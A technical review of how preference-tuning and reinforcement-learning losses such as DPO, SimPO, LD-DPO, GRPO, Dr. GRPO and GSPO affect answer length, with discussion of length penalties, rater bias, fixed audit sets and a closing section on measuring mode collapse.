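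The middle column matters most for finding the cause. DPO had added only one token to the average answer, yet the length penalty, SimPO and SamPO each cut about 45 tokens. LD-DPO also did more than cancel whatever DPO had added, since its answers were shorter than the starting model's for all six models.

In the same six comparisons, by contrast, SimPO's answers were always shorter than DPO's but longer than the starting model's, as one would expect if averaging weakens a length preference in the labels without removing it.

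On other data, the repairs can fail to shorten answers, or even lengthen them. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the HH conversations, SamPO cut the average answer from DPO's 250 tokens to 113. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO raised the average from DPO's 54 tokens to 70. Ferrara and colleagues also got longer answers from SamPO than from DPO on MultiPref. If the summed loss lengthened answers by itself and SamPO removed the cause, SamPO should shorten answers on every dataset where DPO lengthens them.

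Repeated training may weaken the repairs too. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) separately tested a length penalty on the reward and the loss from Park and colleagues in iterative DPO, where each round adds new preference data. Both had only a limited effect on length. The paper's own method, which tries to keep the preferences in the data from becoming more biased during training, reduced length further.

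An ablation in the LD-DPO paper applied the discount to only the chosen answer, only the rejected one, or both, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. Average length on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 393 tokens with DPO to 352, 351 and 308, respectively. The separate reductions of 41 and 42 tokens add up to nearly the joint reduction of 85. By this measure, the rejected answers matter as much as the chosen ones, although the paper attributes verbosity mainly to the promotion of long chosen answers. The similar reductions fit the token-level gradient, in which promotion and suppression initially have equal influence on length.

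### Summing over tokens without long answers

If summing over tokens inevitably made models wordy, every loss that sums should do it. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, describe one that doesn't seem to. Their method, TPO, uses three answers to each prompt, the best of which is the gold answer, $y_{\text{gold}}$. If $L(y)$ is the policy's log-probability for an answer, summed over its tokens, the loss is

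$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[L(y_w) - L(y_l)]\big) - \alpha\,L(y_{\text{gold}}).$$

The first part of TPO's loss compares the two sums without dividing by length, and the second trains the model to imitate the gold answer. Saeidi and colleagues compared answer lengths on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical prompts, and found TPO among the three best methods for length in every setting. When they trained on only 5,000 examples, TPO produced shorter answers and the best scores. The gold answers weren't systematically shorter than the others, so the model wasn't simply imitating short examples.

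This counts against a strict claim that summing causes verbosity. Summing could still cause it in DPO, because TPO also drops the reference model and adds the imitation term. The imitation term trains the model toward answers of ordinary length, which could offset pressure from the other term toward longer ones. Results from Lu and colleagues support this explanation, since adding a similar imitation term to DPO cut Tulu 2's answers from 372 tokens to 308, and Pythia's on HH from 250 to 41.

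TPO-L, a version of TPO that averages over tokens and adds a target margin, is a closer test of the effect of summing. When Saeidi and colleagues trained from a base model, TPO-L wrote shorter answers than TPO in most settings, though not with 5,000 examples. Summing may therefore add some length even here. But they also found that raising the target margin made answers longer despite the averaging, so summing over tokens is not the only part of the loss that affects length.

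### What makes the comparison fair

The same $\beta$ can train a model harder under one loss than under another. An averaged loss divides the margin by the length of the answer, so it needs a much larger $\beta$. The *LFM2 Technical Report* uses $\beta = 5$ with an averaged loss, which is 0.025 per token for a 200-token answer, compared with 0.1 per token in a common DPO setting. Meng and colleagues found that every method they tested, including DPO, needed its own tuning to perform well.

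Losses with the same name can also differ. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the opposite experiment, which keeps the loss and training settings fixed for each model and changes the preference dataset. Those runs use a length-normalised version of DPO, so a difference they show between two datasets may not appear under the summed loss.

The effect of a length penalty depends heavily on its coefficient, $\alpha$. The LD-DPO team set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Ferrara and colleagues report that 0.02, a published value, made their smaller model's answers collapse to 138 tokens on MultiPref, and they used 0.005 instead. For a pair whose answers differ by 200 tokens, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 shifts the margin by 10, 0.02 shifts it by 4, and 0.005 shifts it by 1. The longer answer's advantage in the MultiPref labels is only about 1 in log-odds, so the shifts from the two larger values far exceed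 it. Yet at 0.05 the LD-DPO team's models wrote answers of reasonable length on UltraFeedback, so a value tuned on one dataset doesn't carry over to another.

That team also tried ten values of $\rho$ for its own method but used fixed settings for the others. It picked the best values on the same benchmarks it used to report results. Some of LD-DPO's lead in quality could come from this extra tuning. The tuning is less likely to explain the reduction in length, because answers shortened steadily as $\rho$ fell from 1 to 0.5 and changed less below that.

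Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison in *AdaDPO*, which proposes a loss that rebalances the pushes on chosen and rejected answers. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO and with the new loss at the same 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. Answers from the best DPO run averaged 1,933 characters, slightly shorter than the starting model's 1,976, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% to 46.4%. The new loss gave shorter answers than DPO in 12 of the 16 combinations. If the two losses were equivalent and the runs independent, the new loss would give shorter answers in 12 or more combinations about 4% of the time.

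So DPO can greatly improve this model's scores without lengthening its answers. In the LD-DPO paper, DPO from the same starting model lengthened answers by 67 tokens. The difference could come from tuning or from the data. The AdaDPO experiments follow a setup from Meng and colleagues in which the starting model writes the answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, and preference pairs made from those answers may favour length less.

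A loss can shorten answers simply by changing the model less, so the distance from the reference model needs checking. On HH at $\beta = 0.1$, the length-penalised model of Park and colleagues produced responses almost half as long as the DPO model's and had a higher win rate, but its KL divergence from the reference model was less than 40% of the DPO model's. From that comparison alone, either the penalty or the smaller change could explain the shorter answers. In their runs at a smaller $\beta$, the model moved further from the reference model without its answers growing longer, so the penalty was at least partly responsible.

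Training with several random seeds shows which differences are larger than the variation between runs. On MultiPref, the 8-billion-parameter model of Ferrara and colleagues averaged 378 tokens with DPO and 383 with SamPO. Their three seeds give 95% intervals of about five and three tokens, so this difference could be due to chance. A single run of each might have suggested that SamPO lengthens answers at this scale. The smaller model's increase under SamPO, from 385 to 421 tokens, is far outside its intervals.

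Finally, length is hard to interpret without a measure of quality, and an ordinary win rate may not be enough. In the HH experiment of Lu and colleagues, SimPO's answers averaged under 15 tokens. Where the preferred answer in the data offered to provide some links, the model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time. Lu and colleagues used nearly the same training settings for every method, so SimPO may have done badly because those settings didn't suit it.

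Park and colleagues made the reverse comparison, matching length and then comparing quality. Their penalised models with a small $\beta$ had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH, and nearly 15% higher on the Reddit summaries, than unpenalised models with answers of about the same length. This is good evidence that the penalty is useful in training, but it doesn't show whether the penalty removes the cause of the lengthening.

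### What a successful repair proves

A length penalty shortens answers regardless of what made them long. For example, the labels might favour longer and shorter answers equally often, with the two answers in each pair differing by 100 tokens and $\alpha = 0.01$. At the start of training, a pair gets a weight of 0.27 if the chosen answer is longer and 0.73 if it is shorter. The model therefore learns to give shorter answers, even though neither the labels nor the ordinary DPO loss favoured length at that point.

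The penalty can also be read as a correction to the labels. Suppose raters give each extra token a bonus of $\alpha$ in log-odds. The penalised loss then has the same optimum as ordinary DPO with raters who give no such bonus. Adding the penalty changes only the loss, but it may have exactly the same effect as relabelling the data. Shorter answers under the new loss therefore don't establish on their own that the quirk comes from the objective. The quirk would also have to persist when the labels are neutral.

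SamPO and LD-DPO don't explicitly penalize each token, but they still reduce the influence of long answers' extra tokens, including whatever the raters liked about them. Success with these methods is therefore not necessarily more informative than success with an explicit length penalty. The LD-DPO paper attributes the poor results at $\rho = 0$ to the loss of genuine preferences carried by the longer text. Nearly all these studies lack a run with balanced labels and ordinary DPO. If that run shows no lengthening, the modified losses were countering amplification of a length preference in the labels.

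### How much of the lengthening comes from rater bias

Ferrara and colleagues tried to separate the raters' bias from the quality of the answers within a single training run. Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, uses the margin

$$m_\theta + b_k\,\big[\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big],$$

where $\delta(y)$ is 1 if the answer has at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner and 0 otherwise, and $b_k$ is rater $k$'s bias towards such answers. This has the same form as the length penalty, but training estimates the biases from the votes instead of taking a value that the developer chose. When a rater with a positive bias picks the longer answer, the bias explains part of the choice and the model learns less from it.

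They trained two models on MultiPref. One version of the method estimates a single bias for all raters, and the other adds a deviation for each rater. The last column of the table gives their check for a remaining length preference in the smaller model. It is the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting held-out votes where one answer was much longer, minus its accuracy on the other votes.

| | Qwen2.5 0.5B, tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, tokens | Accuracy gap, 0.5B |
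|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.126 |
| Bias-adjusted, shared bias | 341 | 344 | 0.019 |
| Bias-adjusted, with individual deviations | 335 | 347 | 0.001 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.005 | 311 | 317 | −0.040 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.088 |

Bias adjustment removed 45–51% of the length that DPO had added, without moving the models further from the reference model than DPO did. The length penalty removed 77–89%, but its accuracy gap is negative. Ferrara and colleagues take this to mean that the penalty reversed the bias, creating a new preference for shorter answers.

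The experiment can't show that the raters caused half of the lengthening and the loss caused the rest. One of several problems is that the raters may have had good reason to prefer some of the longer answers. The method deliberately keeps that part of their preference, which comes from the labels just as the bias does. For the smaller model, the estimated bias settled at about 0.8 in log-odds, below the 0.99 from a simple count of wins, because the method attributes some of those wins to quality.

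The yes-or-no definition of a long answer also leaves some length bias uncorrected. When neither answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the bias term is zero, so the loss does not correct a preference for the slightly longer answer. At a small $\beta$, training can amplify even a slight preference like this. The method also treats an answer three times as long as the other the same as one 1.5 times as long.

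Votes can't separate a shared bias from quality. In these runs, the split between the two came from where training started, with every bias at zero and the policy equal to the reference model. A different starting point would remove a different share of the extra length and fit the votes just as well.

The accuracy gap gives the best argument that something else is at work. In the smaller model, it was close to zero after bias adjustment, yet answers were still about 50 tokens longer than the starting model's. Either a bias in the loss or better answers that happen to be longer could explain the extra tokens. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward can look neutral on answers in a dataset while favouring length in text the model writes itself, so a small gap doesn't rule out a remaining preference for length. In the larger model, the gap after adjustment was 0.034 or 0.046, compared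 with 0.095 under DPO, so some of the bias probably remained.

For the smaller model, the penalty removed 77% of the added length and the shared-bias method removed 45%. These shares add up to 122%, so the two methods must be removing some of the same tokens, and the shares can't be treated as separate parts of a whole. To find the loss's contribution, one would train ordinary DPO on a version of MultiPref with balanced lengths and measure how much the answers still grew.

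### A shorter but overconfident model

A repair can also replace one quirk with another. In the run where answer length collapsed to 138 tokens, the share of answers with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% in the starting model. The raters had favoured Markdown about as strongly as length, and once the loss penalised length, the model used more Markdown instead.

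Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) produced a more harmful case in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO. They subtracted $\lambda$ from each reward for every 100 tokens in the answer, and ran four seeds for each $\lambda$ value of 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
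|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the training a complete success. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Training without the penalty had left TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence at the original model's level, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

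Lamparth and colleagues explain the change as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already give it lower scores. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase of uncertainty to correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models in picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average.

The explanation is plausible, but it accounts better for the confidence than for the errors. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell much more. The penalty may also have reduced accuracy directly, because shorter answers can leave out reasoning or facts that the model needed. Separating these explanations would require an experiment with the same length penalty but a reward model that does not penalize hedging. The experiment also used an explicit reward, and nobody has yet shown the same trade-off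 with the DPO version of the penalty.

Length can also be correlated with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore increase sycophancy. It didn't measurably do so in the GRPO runs, which shows that penalizing one of two correlated behaviors may change the other but won't necessarily.

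### Why a fixed audit set can't detect the trade

Developers often test a repaired reward on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. They check that the reward no longer rises with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot tell from any score of this kind whether a repair removed a bias, moved it to another attribute, or went too far and lowered quality, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

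This is because the trained policy's behaviour also depends on the reference model, which these scores leave out. In their proof, Lamparth and colleagues keep the reward, the repair, the true quality and the audit set fixed and vary only the reference model. The four reference models they construct lead to four different outcomes, from a clean success to a harmful overcorrection, while every score on the audit set stays the same.

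A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose two reference models each write half long and half short answers, and training with a reward for length makes 90% of their answers long. A repair then removes the reward, so the trained policies return to half long and half short. The first model hedges in 30% of its answers, whatever their length. The second hedges in 50% of its long answers and 10% of its short ones.

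| | Hedging with the length reward | Hedging after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| First reference model | 30% | 30% |
| Second reference model | 46% | 30% |

The repair has no side effect on the first model, but it makes the second model hedge a third less often. The reward is the same in both cases, so it gives a fixed set of answers the same scores.

The gap also appears with published repairs. Lamparth and colleagues retested one that adjusts rewards according to the overall relationship between reward and length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That correlation pools answers to all prompts, but only the correlation within a prompt matters when a model chooses among answers to that prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the repair, and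 for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. In one test on school mathematics, using a reward repaired this way to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reports enough to show that it removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared in retests they ran themselves. Twelve others measured the quality of the resulting policy's outputs and found an improvement, but didn't report what happened to other habits. The remaining 13 didn't measure how output quality changed.

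According to a second theorem, it would be enough to have samples from the optimised policies before and after the repair, with measurements of true quality and of every other habit that might have changed. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-$N$ selection with the repaired reward. They advise reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with two reference models from different families. They also recommend reporting the scale of the reward before and after the repair, because changing the scale alters amplification just as changing $\beta$ does.

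Comparing DPO losses means sampling from the models trained with the old and new loss and measuring other habits as well as length. Length-controlled win rates show whether the answers improved overall, but not which other habits changed.

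## Response length in training without preference labels

Changing the loss on preference data rarely shows where extra length comes from, because the raters usually favoured longer answers. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers removes the raters. The model attempts mathematics problems, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. No rater's preference for length can affect this reward, so any change in length during training must come from the task, the starting model, or the loss and its settings.

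The task can still favour one length over another. Writing out more steps may make a right answer more likely, which favours longer answers, while a cap on length favours shorter ones because the program marks an unfinished answer as wrong. The control also works only if the check itself supplies the reward. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether an answer would pass the check, then used the network's score as the reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, longer ones scored lower (the correlation was −0.43), and a policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning. Long answers were more often wrong, so the network had probably learned to use length as a clue. A reward model can therefore acquire a length preference even from labels that record only correctness.

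### How GRPO weights each answer

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem the policy samples a group of $G$ answers. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If half of the answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. Leaving out the clipping that limits each update, GRPO maximises the average of

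$$\frac{A_1\bar\rho_1+\dots+A_G\bar\rho_G}{G},\qquad \bar\rho_i=\frac{\rho_{i,1}+\dots+\rho_{i,T_i}}{T_i},$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer.

Dividing by $T_i$ spreads each answer's advantage over its tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a penalty of 0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens and 0.001 per token if it has 1,000, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Short right answers likewise get a larger reward per token than long ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favours shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

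This doesn't yet show which way the average length moves, because every group that teaches the model anything contains both right and wrong answers. In the simplified model of stopping used earlier for DPO, with stopping probability $h$, an answer of $T$ tokens changes the stopping logit by $1-hT$ times its weight. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total push towards stopping is proportional to

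$$\text{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\Big)_{\text{right}} - \text{mean}\Big(\frac{1}{T}\Big)_{\text{wrong}} \quad\text{with the division, and}\quad h\,\big(\text{mean}(T)_{\text{wrong}} - \text{mean}(T)_{\text{right}}\big) \quad\text{without it.}$$

*Cliff* (2026) reaches the second result by counting tokens. When every token has equal weight, training lengthens answers only if the correct answers are longer than the incorrect ones.

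If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of lengths, both expressions are zero, so the division doesn't lengthen answers by itself. It lengthens them when wrong answers vary more in length than right ones. Suppose a group has two right answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong ones of 100 and 500. The average lengths match, so the undivided loss doesn't change the model's tendency to stop. With the division, the short wrong answer gets five times as large a penalty per token as the long one, and the model learns to stop later. If the right answers varied more, it would learn to stop sooner.

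Right and wrong answers needn't balance at every point in the text. Some phrases appear mostly in failing attempts, and a real model can learn a separate tendency to stop after them. If half of those attempts are 100 tokens long and half are 1,000, their undivided penalties cancel exactly, but penalties divided by length push the model away from stopping. This could make wrong answers longer without changing the length of right ones.

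### Which average is neutral?

Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO, another variant, averages over all the tokens in a group. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends averaging within each answer first, arguing that this removes the bias and that averaging over tokens rewards length. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, find a bias in both kinds of averaging and propose averaging over tokens separately for right and wrong answers.

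These sources disagree because each rule equalises something different.

| Rule | Weight on each token | Total weight of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per answer (GRPO) | Advantage ÷ the answer's length | The same at any length |
| Constant divisor (Dr. GRPO) | Advantage ÷ a constant | Proportional to its length |
| Per token (DAPO) | Advantage ÷ all tokens in the group | Proportional to its length within the group |
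| Balanced aggregation | Advantage ÷ average length of the right (or wrong) answers | Proportional to its length among answers of the same kind |

When every token counts equally, long answers have more total weight, as Verma says, but this means a long wrong answer gets a larger total penalty, which discourages length. The penalty Verma describes, spread thinly across a long answer's tokens, arises under per-answer averaging, which Dr. GRPO removes.

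If the aim is to maximise the expected reward, dividing by a constant is the neutral choice. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the gradient of the expected reward gives every token its answer's full advantage, and a constant changes only the size of the step. Averaging over a group's tokens also treats the answers to one problem evenly, but it gives less weight to problems that draw long answers. The unbiased gradient still shortens answers if right answers are shorter, which is correct given that aim.

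Huang and colleagues support their account with a plot of the training loss for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The loss stays far above zero with per-token averaging and close to zero with per-answer averaging and balanced aggregation. This difference mostly follows from how the three rules compute the loss. Until the policy moves away from the one that wrote the answers, per-answer averaging and balanced aggregation both give a loss of exactly zero, because the advantages cancel. Per-token averaging weights each advantage by the answer's length, so its loss is positive whenever wrong answers are longer. The plot therefore confirms that wrong answers were longer, but not that anything had gone wrong in training.

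The accuracy results are also mixed. In the same experiments, per-token averaging gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B higher peak accuracy on both training sets, by 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, while Qwen3-1.7B finished higher with per-answer averaging, by 1.2 and 2.7 points. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed the normalisation one step at a time in a model with 1 billion parameters. Two runs with Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% on school mathematics, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, a gain no larger than the difference between seeds. Those runs lasted only 80 steps, and the disputed effect is on length, not accuracy.

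### Runs with and without the division

Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy held up. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference in overall length.

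The derivation predicts the largest difference for wrong answers, so this is good evidence that the loss caused part of the growth. It doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by response length, though, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, and that changes how much each problem counts.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of dividing by answer length, because it compares per-answer with per-token averaging. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, per-answer averaging left wrong answers much longer than right ones, as did DRPO, a different method that also averages within each answer. Both methods trained stably on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose answers to the same problem varied far less in length (a standard deviation of 0.45 times the mean, compared with 1.10 times for the Qwen3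 model). The derivation predicts this too, since the division matters only to the extent that lengths differ.

Measuring right and wrong answers separately can also mislead. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, right answers to school mathematics problems still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which tend to get longer answers. The average length of wrong answers can therefore increase even if the model's answer to each problem stays the same length. Comparing two losses at similar accuracy, as Liu and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

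In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to imitate only its own right answers on Countdown, a number puzzle, and the length of its answers hardly changed. When training also penalized wrong answers, right answers grew slightly longer, and wrong ones grew substantially longer after an initial dip. GRPO produced the same pattern. The penalty on wrong answers therefore seems to drive the growth. It also raised accuracy, which was 65.9% with the wrong answers included and 53.6% without them, so the two models failed on different sets of problems.

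### The same division in PPO code

Common PPO code also contains this division, although the written objective doesn't. Liu and colleagues found it in all five codebases they inspected: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. The division comes from a helper function that averages the loss over an answer's tokens, and it predates GRPO's publication. Replacing the token count with a constant, such as the maximum answer length, restores the written objective.

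SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO to reproduce the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's response length. Anyone comparing the published formulas would have taken this as evidence that the growth didn't depend on GRPO's division, but both projects' code contained the same division by mistake. Comparing two algorithms can show whether part of the loss causes a quirk only if their code differs in that part.

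### When the division makes answers shorter

Group sequence policy optimization, or GSPO, is a 2025 successor to GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. It replaces the token ratios with

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. The exponent puts a factor of $1/T_i$ into the gradient, so GSPO weights tokens much as GRPO does. But when Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained a Qwen2.5 model on questions about images and changed only the loss, answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

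They attribute the difference to clipping. GSPO drops a whole answer from the update once its ratio leaves a narrow range around 1. Their range ran from 0.002 below 1 to 0.0025 above it, so wrong answers, whose probability training pushes down, reached the limit sooner. Right answers then dominated the update, and with the division, training on right answers favours short ones. The same happens in the simplified model, where the pushes no longer cancel if there are only right answers, and short answers become more likely. A run with a symmetrical range would test the explanation directly.

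Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i\,A_i\,T_i.$$

This cancels the $1/T_i$ in the gradient. With LUSPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 3,940 tokens per answer, compared with 2,611 with GSPO, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 11,014, compared with 6,757. Removing the division lengthened answers here, but it had shortened them in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Whether the division lengthens or shortens answers depends on whether right or wrong answers dominate the updates and on how widely their lengths vary.

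The training problems matter as well. Liu, Yin and colleagues also trained the image model on a mixture that added harder mathematics problems.

| | Image questions only | Image questions and harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | Answers collapse in length | Answers grow |
| LUSPO | Length stays stable | Answers stay longer than with GSPO |

The collapse results from the interaction between the loss and the problems, since changing either one prevents it. The training used no preference labels, but the problems had the same role that skewed labels have in preference tuning.

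Other results confirm that answers can get longer or shorter under plain GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with it to answer questions about sound ended up writing almost nothing, apparently because short answers earned just as much reward. Nohara and colleagues reversed the direction of the drift by changing the batch sizes. Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers got steadily shorter when they sampled answers to 512 problems at a time and updated the model on 32 of them at once, but steadily longer when they used 64 problems for both steps. Someone comparing losses used by two different teams could easily mistake an effect of batch size for an effect of the loss.

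### Useful reasoning or an artefact?

Many researchers took DeepSeek-R1-Zero's increasingly long answers as a sign that it was learning to reason, for instance by checking its own work. If so, the growth should persist when the division by length is removed and should appear in correct answers, and preventing it should reduce accuracy. If the growth is instead an artefact of the division, it should continue without gains in reward, occur mostly in wrong answers, and shrink when the division is removed.

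Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence. Answers still got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the division can't have caused all of the growth. The later growth under GRPO, when the reward was levelling off, looks much more like an artefact of the division. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers contain self-reflection more often than its base model's do, but that answers with self-reflection aren't necessarily more accurate.

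LUSPO's longer answers were also more accurate. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 76.3% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, when trained with LUSPO and 59.2% when trained with GSPO. This fits the view that GSPO had been cutting useful reasoning short, but LUSPO also changes how strongly the model learns from each answer, which could raise accuracy on its own.

In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained one set of models on only wrong answers and another on only right ones, then capped answers at 8,192 tokens. On the 2024 AIME, the cap lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong answers by 3.9 points, and that of the one trained on right answers by 1.3. Learning from wrong answers therefore seems to have produced more long answers, and some of them needed the extra tokens, because the cap turned them from right to wrong.

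Nohara and colleagues measured how length affects accuracy by training many policies with length penalties of different strengths. Accuracy usually rose with length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a penalty, its answers averaged over 12,000 tokens and it scored 19.5%. Doubling the evaluation's length limit didn't change the overall pattern, so truncation was not the reason the long answers failed. On the harder 2025 AIME, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length, from 13.3% to 21.5%.

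Nohara and colleagues sampled many responses to each problem and found that the most common answer was right more often as responses got longer. But individual answers also varied more widely around it, which made any single attempt less dependable.

The unpenalised runs used per-token averaging, so the division can't explain why their answers grew past the most accurate length. In the simplified model, per-token averaging should lengthen answers only if right answers are longer than wrong answers to the same problem. Average lengths pooled across problems can't show whether they were, because hard problems produce both long answers and wrong ones. The simplified model can also lengthen an answer only by stopping later, whereas a real model can learn a habit, such as checking each step, that makes its answers longer. Excess length alone is therefore not evidence of a biased loss.

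### What carries over to preference tuning

The division by length doesn't explain why ordinary DPO lengthens answers, because the DPO loss sums over tokens. A DPO pair's push on the stopping logit, $h(T_l - T_w)$, has the same form as under the undivided loss here, with the rejected answer in place of the wrong ones. The length-averaged version, $1/T_w - 1/T_l$, matches GRPO. The two expressions have the same sign for a single pair, but across many pairs their signs can differ, so length-normalised DPO can change answer length even when the chosen and rejected answers have the same average length.

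The lesson also applies to RLHF with PPO or GRPO, where the division can act alongside a reward model that scores longer answers higher. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a learned reward doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper's method, which rescales the reward according to length, kept the average at 1,178 and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. The paper attributes the doubling to the reward, which is probably the larger cause, but changing the reward would also offset any effect of the loss that lengthens answers. The same uncertainty affects the GRPO experiment in which Lamparth and colleagues traded length for overconfidence. Repeating such runs with a constant divisor and the original reward would show how much the division contributes.

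Researchers who train on checked answers often drop the KL penalty, as Liu and colleagues and Nohara and colleagues did, because a program can check answers reliably however far the policy moves. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the starting model, and even a slight link between length and correctness can keep growing for as long as training continues. Preference tuning normally keeps the penalty, so the size of a length drift in these experiments doesn't predict its size in preference tuning.

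## Loss of variety: explanations from the labels and from the objective

If you ask a tuned model for a joke about coffee five times, it may tell the same joke five times. Researchers call this mode collapse (a mode is a peak in a distribution). The model puts most of its probability on one or a few responses, even though many others would be just as good. Some researchers attribute this to raters' tastes and others to the objective, but both groups argue from the same closed-form optimum.

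### Measuring variety

The simplest measure is the collision probability, the chance that two responses sampled independently for the same prompt are identical. If the possible responses have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

$$C = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots,$$

and $1/C$ is the effective number of choices. Three equally likely jokes give an effective number of 3. If one joke has a probability of 90% and the other two have 5% each, the effective number is only 1.2.

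Long texts almost never match word for word, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also uses a version that averages the similarity between responses. It divides the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the models had median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, meaning their answers varied less than people's. On programming problems, the medians ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved ratios above and below 1 closer to 1. Training therefore doesn't always reduce a model's variety, and whether a model has too little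 depends on what it is compared with.

The choice of measure can reverse the result. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 stories per prompt from versions of the open model Olmo 3. The final reasoning model used more varied wording than the pretrained model, but its stories were more similar in meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

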